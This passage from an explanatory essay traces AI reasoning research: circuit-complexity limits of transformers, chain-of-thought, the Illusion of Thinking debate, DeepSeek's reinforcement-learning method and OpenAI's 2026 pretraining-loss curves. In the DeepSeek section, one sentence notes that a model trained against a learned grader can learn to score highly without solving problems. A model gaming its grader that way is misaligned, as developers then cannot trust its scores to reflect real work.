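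The November proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't help either. It shows that algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, need more than a polynomial number of operations to compute a certain function of a matrix. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), theorist Lance Fortnow explained that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, because ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that proving P ≠ NP is difficult because it requires showing, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on some problem, and theorists don't really know why networks are as powerful as they are.

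Fortnow still thought it would be incredibly surprising if TC0 contained all of P. But Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that recent AI has shown circuits of this type to be far more powerful than theorists expected. A trained network benefits from the results of a long computation, stored in its weights before it receives any question. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested using transformers to test conjectures that certain problems lie outside TC0. If a transformer learned such a problem and then solved much longer examples perfectly, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0 after all.

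### Is recognition shallow?

The circuit results suggest why neural networks succeeded at perception before reasoning. AlexNet can apply its filters to all the patches of a photograph at the same time, and a few more layers combine the results, so recognition looks like a shallow, parallel computation. Human recognition also seems to take few sequential steps. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and recorded their brain activity. The signals for photographs with and without an animal diverged after about 150 milliseconds. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so the brain can have used at most a few dozen steps in a row to tell them apart.

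ResNet need not contradict this, even though errors fell sharply as networks grew from 8 layers to 152. In 2016 Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis showed that a much wider ResNet with only 16 layers could beat versions with a thousand layers on small photographs, so much of what depth had contributed must have been extra computation and parameters, which width can also supply.

Tracing a line is a harder test of the claim. The task is visual, but people cannot tell at a glance whether two dots in a tangle of curves lie on the same curve. Pierre Jolicoeur and colleagues found in 1986 that people take longer the farther apart the dots are along the curve. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's result, a closely related problem, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, is at least as hard as any problem a transformer can solve in one pass.

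So the description fits object recognition but not vision as a whole. Some tasks that people think of as reasoning are also shallow in this sense. Long multiplication, for example, takes a person many steps but lies in TC0.

### How written steps add depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. When a language model writes a token, it adds the token to its input and runs all its layers again, so the first layer can use a result from the last. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in a row. With the five objects, the model can write out the new row after each swap. A few layers are enough to work out each row, because it depends only on the previous row and the next swap. The same network can then handle a series of any length that fits in its input.

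Guhao Feng and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations. They proved that if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly must grow faster than any power of the problem's length. They also proved that a transformer of constant size can solve both kinds of problem by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. In their experiments, transformers that had to answer directly failed, while those trained on worked solutions learned to produce correct ones.

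In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal determined how the number of written steps changes what a transformer can compute, assuming a small change to how the network rescales its numbers between layers:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | All problems that need one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking five objects |
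| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with only a constant number of bits per number. With T written steps, such a network can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can, because it can write down the output of one gate at a time. In their experiments, transformers trained to combine rearrangements of five objects were much more accurate with written steps, especially when they had few layers.

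Researchers observed the effect before they had the theory. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) gave the largest PaLM model eight sample problems before each question from GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. PaLM solved about 18 percent of the questions when the samples contained only answers, and about 57 percent, with the same parameters, when they also contained worked steps.

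Two of their control experiments help explain why. In one, the model wrote dots before its answer, about as many as there were characters in the equation it needed, and did no better than without steps. Dots give a model more tokens to compute with, but they are all the same, so they carry no result from one pass to the next. In the other, the model wrote its steps after the answer and did no better this way either. This counts against the idea that the worked examples work only by helping the model retrieve relevant knowledge.

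Adding more steps eventually stops helping. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. To lengthen its reasoning, they inserted the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early.

| Thinking tokens | Problems solved (percent) |
|---|---|
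| 0 | 23 |
| 2,000 | 47 |
| 6,000 | 63 |
| 12,000 | 67 |
| 20,000 | 73 |
| 24,000 | 67 |

The final drop is only two problems, so it may be chance. The first 2,000 tokens still added more than the next 22,000. When the model split the same 24,000 tokens across three separate attempts and merged them into one answer, it solved 80 percent. With so few problems, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model can waste much of a single long attempt.

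### What a network can express and what it learns

With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle run any efficient procedure. So a claim that such a model can't do something is mostly a claim that training won't find the right parameters or that the task would take too much computation.

*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that networks able to approximate the same functions can differ widely in what they learn. The paper compared three designs. An ordinary network receives all the objects in a problem as a single long list. Deep Sets processes each object separately and adds up the results. A graph neural network (GNN) compares every pair of objects and updates its description of each one, and can repeat this several times. All three can approximate the functions in question, and Xu and colleagues tuned each one until it fitted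 its training examples perfectly, so any difference on new examples came from what the networks had learned.

The differences were large. Every design except the ordinary network did well at finding the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. Deep Sets failed at questions about the two objects furthest apart, which require comparing pairs. Only GNNs with enough rounds of updating could find the cheapest route to a monster. Even they failed to tell whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, a problem with no known fast solution. A network designed around exhaustive search learned to solve it.

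A standard algorithm for finding the shortest route repeats one simple update. For each place, it adds each neighbour's distance from the start to the length of the last stretch, and keeps the smallest total. A GNN's design already contains the repetition, so training only has to find the update, whereas an ordinary network has to learn the entire loop as one function. Xu and colleagues measured how well a network's structure matches an algorithm by multiplying the number of the network's modules by the number of examples that the hardest module needs. For a simple task that compares all pairs among k objects, their bound on the number of examples required is on the order of k² times larger for an ordinary network than for a GNN, or about a hundred times larger for ten objects.

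Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes that training supplies the correct result of every intermediate step, which they acknowledged is not available in practice. Worked solutions do supply these results. A model trained on them learns to do one step at a time, and it repeats the process by writing out each step. This would explain why Feng and colleagues' transformers learned from derivations what they could not learn from answers alone, though Xu and colleagues did not study language models.

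### Multiplication

Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested whether a network learns through training a procedure that it can certainly represent. GPT-4, answering directly, got 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right and almost none with four or five digits. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on numbers of the same lengths as those in its training data but failed on longer ones. Training it on every line of the schoolbook method had the same result.

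The models often got the first and last digits right even when the answer was wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a shortcut. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of carrying out the method. They also argued that if every step has some chance of error, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps.

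Multiplication lies in TC0, so the circuit limit cannot explain why these models failed. Their failure on longer numbers resembles the failure on SCAN's longer commands. The exponential argument doesn't establish a permanent barrier, because the chance of error per step can be reduced. Cutting it to a tenth makes solutions about ten times as long feasible.

### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of these reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size and used a simulator to check every move. In the best known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at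 least 2^n − 1 moves.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a size that varied by model and puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they wrote less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as signs of a fundamental barrier.

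*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the experiments confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A complete list of moves for a large tower is extremely long, so a model may stop because the list would not fit in the space it has. Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the simulator marked the models wrong for failing to do it.

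Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and, in a revised version, dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that their main result still holds, because the models failed on much smaller puzzles and long before they ran out of space. The first wrong move came at around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 disks, and typically within the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10 disks.

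The reply rules out the space limit as a general explanation, but those numbers suggest a more ordinary one, which is that the model has a small chance of error on each move. A first error after 40 to 100 moves corresponds to an error rate of about 1 to 2.5 percent a move. The table shows how often a model would finish if every move carried the same risk.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99 percent accuracy per move (percent) | Success at 99.9 percent (percent) |
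|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 |

The reasoning models' success rate on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, about where it would for a model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse when the success rate is plotted against the number of disks.

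Shojaee and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. It still collapsed, one disk earlier than before. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but errors could remain without it because a model's most likely move can also be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are stronger evidence against a constant error rate, because it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

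Output length and accumulated slips cannot explain the failures on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time should succeed about nine times out of ten. The models mostly failed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of this puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models failed to find a plan for an unfamiliar problem, as the sceptics of 2017 would have predicted. This result is the most informative about reasoning, although the Tower of Hanoi attracted more attention.

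### How success falls with length

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length and network size more systematically. It used simple tasks of adjustable length: adding up numbers between 0 and 100, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, each tried 100 examples at each of 12 lengths between 2 and 500, and could write up to 75,000 tokens per example.

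On each task, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with length:

success = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−length / s)

The scale s is the increase in length that shrinks the gap between the success rate and its floor to about 37 percent of its previous size. For addition, s was 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, which corresponds to error rates of about 3.7 percent and 0.27 percent per number added.

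The length of list a network could manage grew as the 0.69th power of its number of parameters (95 percent interval for the exponent, 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the length took about 2.7 times the parameters. Laber and colleagues describe this as a potential limitation of naive scaling. The returns do diminish, but slowly by the standards of this field: in the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, halving pretraining loss took about 9,000 times the parameters. If the trend for addition continued, handling lists ten times as long would take a network 28 times larger, or about 2 trillion parameters, which is large but not absurd.

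Correct answers from the 70-billion-parameter model were not systematically shorter than those from the smallest model. Longer problems required longer answers from every model, even when the task was only to look up one item in a list.

All four tasks lie in TC0, so a suitable network could solve them in a single pass. These models failed on long examples even with thousands of written steps available, so the cause must be what they learned, as with multiplication. The numbers may therefore not apply to models trained differently. DeepSeek made the five models by distilling its much larger R1 into existing ones. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), most of them learned from about 800,000 samples selected with R1, and did better than small models DeepSeek tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. The largest of the five started from a different base model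 than the other four, so some of its advantage may not come from size. In 2022, written steps seemed to help with word problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Here a model with 1.5 billion could make some use of them, which shows that the earlier threshold depended heavily on training.

### Running code

Most current models can write a program, run it and read the result, so they don't have to carry out a long procedure themselves without a slip. A program of about ten lines prints the 32,767 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* reports that several models wrote a correct one when asked. Adding 500 numbers takes a single line. The model's chance of error then depends on the length of the program, which hardly changes with the size of the problem.

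Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compared the models to a student in an integration exam, whose teacher knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to find out what happens inside a network, but it matters less to someone who needs the answer. People also use paper or a computer for a thousand-step calculation. Shojaee and colleagues also argued that a model that cannot reliably follow steps will have trouble writing complex programs. Models later succeeded at programming, which counts against this prediction. Writing a long program requires many dependent decisions, but the model can run the program, see an error and correct it, which it cannot do when it has to list moves from memory.

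A tool helps only once the model can specify what to compute. Code can search for a River Crossing solution because the puzzle has exact rules and few possible states. It can't search for a good definition or for the lemma a proof needs unless someone first turns that into a problem a computer can handle. Code also doesn't make a problem easier if every known program would take too long to solve it.

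Fortnow had expected tools to be the main remedy. In a 2022 article, quoted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at adding many numbers or multiplying large ones, and suggested combining it with symbolic mathematical software. To Fortnow, a system that could fill in the details of one of Fortnow's informal proofs and verify them still seemed a long way off. In November 2026, Fortnow wrote about having failed to imagine that models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

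## 2024 to 2026: slower pretraining gains, reinforcement learning, and a new acceleration

Minerva wrote out its steps because the prompt contained worked examples, and its training had never rewarded the steps that led to correct answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to write long chains of thought. Over the next year RL raised scores in mathematics and programming far more than larger networks did, and many people concluded that more pretraining would bring little further improvement. The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that this conclusion was premature.

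### Why scaling seemed to have stalled

In the year and a half after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, other companies matched it, but nobody clearly surpassed it. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from their newest large models. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a lecture that December, he said this was because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall". In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that new laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, although growing evidence suggested that this approach "may be hitting a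 wall".

The evidence was weaker than the reaction suggested. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 65 times as much as GPT-3, and no model released by the end of 2024 had used ten times as much as GPT-4. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, even a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only 11 percent. There was therefore no reason, based on that law, to expect another leap in 2024, and the lack of one could not show that the law had failed.

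GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a better test. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that each half step in the version number had taken about ten times the pretraining compute. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained with RL to reason:

| Test | GPT-4o (percent) | GPT-4.5 (percent) | o3-mini (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
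| AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition | 9 | 37 | 87 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 54 | 71 | 80 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38 | 63 | 15 |

Pretraining was still producing gains in GPT-4.5, which scored four times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics without any training to write long chains of thought, and answered many more factual questions correctly. Many people nonetheless took the model as proof that bigger networks were no longer worthwhile. It cost developers 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, a far cheaper model easily beat it at mathematics, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months. The disappointment was about price, because RL had just become a much cheaper way to improve reasoning.

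### What o1 gained from more compute

o1 solved 74 percent of the AIME 2024 problems when it gave one answer to each, and 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. OpenAI also published two charts of its accuracy on this competition. In one, accuracy rose as OpenAI spent more compute on RL, and in the other it rose as the trained model spent more compute on each answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares the first kind of gain to better intuition (System 1) and the second to more methodical thinking (System 2), the kind that Bengio had said larger networks and datasets would not be enough to produce.

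According to the same essay, many people misread these charts. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line, but compute is on a logarithmic axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, later estimated that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to about 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute added only about half as many points. At that rate, getting the full gain from RL alone would have taken about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so the charts show relative increases in compute but not the amounts used.

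The returns from reinforcement learning (RL) diminish much as those from pretraining do. They looked spectacular in 2024 because developers had been using so little RL that they could increase it a hundredfold without spending much.

### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published both a comparable model, R1, and its method. DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them on each token and had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. An experimental version called R1-Zero then learned to reason from RL alone, in a loop:

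1. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result. A short instruction tells it to reason first and then answer.
2. It writes a group of solutions, for example 16. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.
3. A program gives each solution 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, along with a reward for keeping to the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning.
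4. The program compares each score with the rest of the group:

   advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

5. The learning algorithm changes the parameters so that every token in a solution with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. It limits how far the model can move in one update.
6. The loop starts again with new problems and the slightly changed model.

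Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. If we ignore the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer correct solutions are, the more each one changes the model. If the solutions are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method works only on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

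DeepSeek avoided using a second network as the grader, because a model trained for long enough can learn to get high scores from it without solving the problem. This limits the method to subjects where a program can check answers, mainly mathematics, programming and some science and logic puzzles.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although neither was directly rewarded. But its solutions mixed languages and were hard to read. To address this in R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, applied RL, and used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions. It then trained the base model again on these and 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of RL. R1 scored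 79.8 percent on AIME 2024.

The network had the same number of parameters throughout, so its size could not explain why V3-Base scored only 15.6 percent. The extra training also took little compute. DeepSeek later reported about 147,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for V3. But RL makes poor use of each token. In pretraining, every token has a right answer, whereas in RL a solution of several thousand tokens gets a single score. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

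### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Since RL can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces now and then, it might add nothing that the base model could not do. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in April 2025. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k for k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance in k attempts is:

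pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

After RL, a model can do better with one attempt per problem but worse with many. In a made-up example, the base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average (percent) | After RL, average (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
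| 100 | almost 100 | 50 |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and usually solved more. On one set of university-level problems, with 128 attempts at each, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL-trained version. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made models more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Models distilled from a stronger model, by contrast, found solutions that their own base models could not.

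Rulin Shao and colleagues found further support for this view when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on 500 problems from MATH still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the skill. However, random rewards did little for models from other families, so the result is more a warning about experiments on Qwen than a general finding about RL.

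Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts can sometimes get one right through faulty reasoning. When they used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. Yue and colleagues had already checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one valid solution from the base model for most of them. They checked few problems, and Wen and colleagues used an imperfect grader, so guessing probably explains some but not all of the base models' gains at high numbers of attempts.

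Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Some of the gains may have come from learning an unfamiliar puzzle format, but sampling more answers from the starting model could not have matched the improvement.

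Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran the test closest to the old dispute about recombination. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. They then used RL to train the model on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model got better at nested problems with three or more functions, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems did not have this effect. RL taught the model a kind of combination similar to the one networks had failed at in the SCAN experiment, where they could not apply "twice" to a verb they had learned alone.

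Both sides can be right about their own experiments, because whether a solution is "within reach of the base model" depends on how many attempts the model gets. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a small gain in reliability per step makes a long solution far more likely to succeed, even if RL only makes existing skills more reliable. If RL raised reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent a step, the trained model would need only a few attempts at a 1,000-step solution, while the base model would need about 23,000 and a way to recognize the right one. Yue and colleagues used problems short enough for a few hundred attempts to suffice, but on longer problems, greater reliability is most of what reasoning requires.

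### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

While RL got most of the attention, companies published almost nothing about pretraining. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most of the techniques used to build AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a token the network expected with probability p can be stored in about −log2(p) bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. He proposed that companies use the loss to set shared limits on development until they are better at monitoring their models.

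OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not RL, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from GPT-3.5 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second (from 40 to 47 percent, for example).

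According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. A larger network had thus predicted text better in early 2025, as expected from the scaling laws. OpenAI then went back to base models that were worse at prediction but cheaper to run, so the flat stretch before the bend mostly reflects its choice of which models to sell.

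Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining still worked and had merely become boring compared with RL. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve next to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the loss falls over time in both. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is Anthropic's chief science officer. The heights of the two curves can't be compared directly if the companies use different test data or divide text into tokens differently.

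### Explanations for the bend

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining and then fixed it. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) called this the hypothesis to beat in *gw's Shortform* and criticized METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had far more chips than its last successful run had needed, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw also guessed that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced one of the year's major mathematical proofs. Much of this rests on outside reports about OpenAI, and gw did not claim to be certain.

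A rough calculation shows why the slow start matters. If loss follows a power law in compute with a small exponent, it falls by a nearly constant amount each year when compute grows by a constant factor. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast with unchanged methods, that yearly factor must be raised to the power 7.1. If the compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing 4.4-fold a year, the average that Epoch AI measured across the field, it would have had to start growing about 37,000-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing by only 20 percent a year, 3.6-fold growth would be enough. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore remarkable only if OpenAI had been scaling normally before, and the years of nearly constant loss suggest that it had not.

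Better methods, possibly found with AI's help, could have produced the same bend. Don't Worry About the Vase thought the figures should increase confidence that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. But OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka pointed out that plotting it against training compute would be more useful. That chart would show whether OpenAI had just used more compute, which would keep the points on the old curve, or had found better data or algorithms, which would put them below it.

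Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. The test data are code, and recent models have trained on more code than older ones, so they may have improved more on this sample than they would have on ordinary text. OpenAI acknowledged that the sample is small, and 13 models are few for locating a bend. Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubted this but did not rule it out.

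OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may be another source of error. If a new tokenizer covers the same text with 10 percent fewer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises by 11 percent even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the chart shows, and the real bend is less sharp.

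The best available check on the use of code comes from other companies' models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of open-weight models (those anyone can download) on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all written after the models were trained. It corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three measures correlated strongly, so it is less likely that the choice of code alone created OpenAI's bend, although OpenAI's sample is smaller and comes from a single company.

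### Pretraining, RL and better methods

The clearest evidence of what happens after pretraining comes from comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Since the loss hardly differed, better prediction can't explain the gain of 22 points. The scores match the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. At the index's recent rate of 16.6 points a year, the field's best models take about 16 months to gain 22 points.

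Lorica reasonably credits much of the gain to RL, but o3 also uses far more inference compute because it writes long chains of thought before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. Without RL, a model makes poor use of a long chain of thought, and a model trained with RL but prevented from writing out its reasoning would lose much of what it had learned. Because the two depend on each other, the 22-point gain can't be divided into fixed shares for RL and inference compute.

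Epoch AI compared progress before and after reasoning models on four measures. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of them: the capabilities index, a mathematics index and METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete. These three draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not been training models for this kind of work, so gains from RL may be narrower than the capabilities index suggests. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a smaller acceleration.

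The timing also suggests that RL caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist separated the trend by company and found that only OpenAI's progress had sped up in 2024. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping with AI research, but nobody had explained OpenAI's earlier acceleration that way, when agents were much weaker. Nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic had simply scaled up RL a year after OpenAI. The data are sparse, but a single cause would be a simpler explanation for the two similar accelerations.

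Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from each model's release date and its base model's loss. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so as a rough estimate, improvements that do not lower the loss accounted for about half of that gain.

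That half includes RL, inference compute and every other improvement in later training. All 19 models already reasoned in writing, so the estimate leaves out the first jump, from GPT-4o to o3. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. At OpenAI the split probably changed over time, with later training producing almost all of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and pretraining contributing much more in 2026.

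Pretraining gains come partly from more compute and partly from better data and methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contribution of data from that of network designs and training methods. They trained small models using different combinations of the best public training methods and the best public dataset of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better network designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years.

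This amounts to halving the compute needed about every 13 months, which is slower than the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where the halving times are between six and eight months. The size of the experiments may explain part of the gap. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, about one two-millionth of what GPT-4 took. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small runs but a large benefit in big ones. Patel and Han think the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. If so, scale and better algorithms are not separate causes, because nobody could have used the compute without the algorithms.

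Pretraining and RL depend on each other. Suppose one base model solves a hard problem in 0.1 percent of attempts and a better one solves it in 2 percent. Neither would look competent on a benchmark. But in DeepSeek's method, a model learns from a group of 16 solutions only if at least one is right, which would happen 1.6 percent of the time for the first model and 28 percent for the second. The better model would therefore learn from this problem about 17 times as often. A small gain in pretraining can thus become a large gain after RL, so RL alone doesn't explain the result.

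Loss is also a poor guide to which abilities will appear. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on RL. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss. A forecaster in 2023 who knew the whole loss curve in advance would have expected almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and would have missed the reasoning models.

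## 2025 to 2026: proofs of open problems, and the work that models still fail

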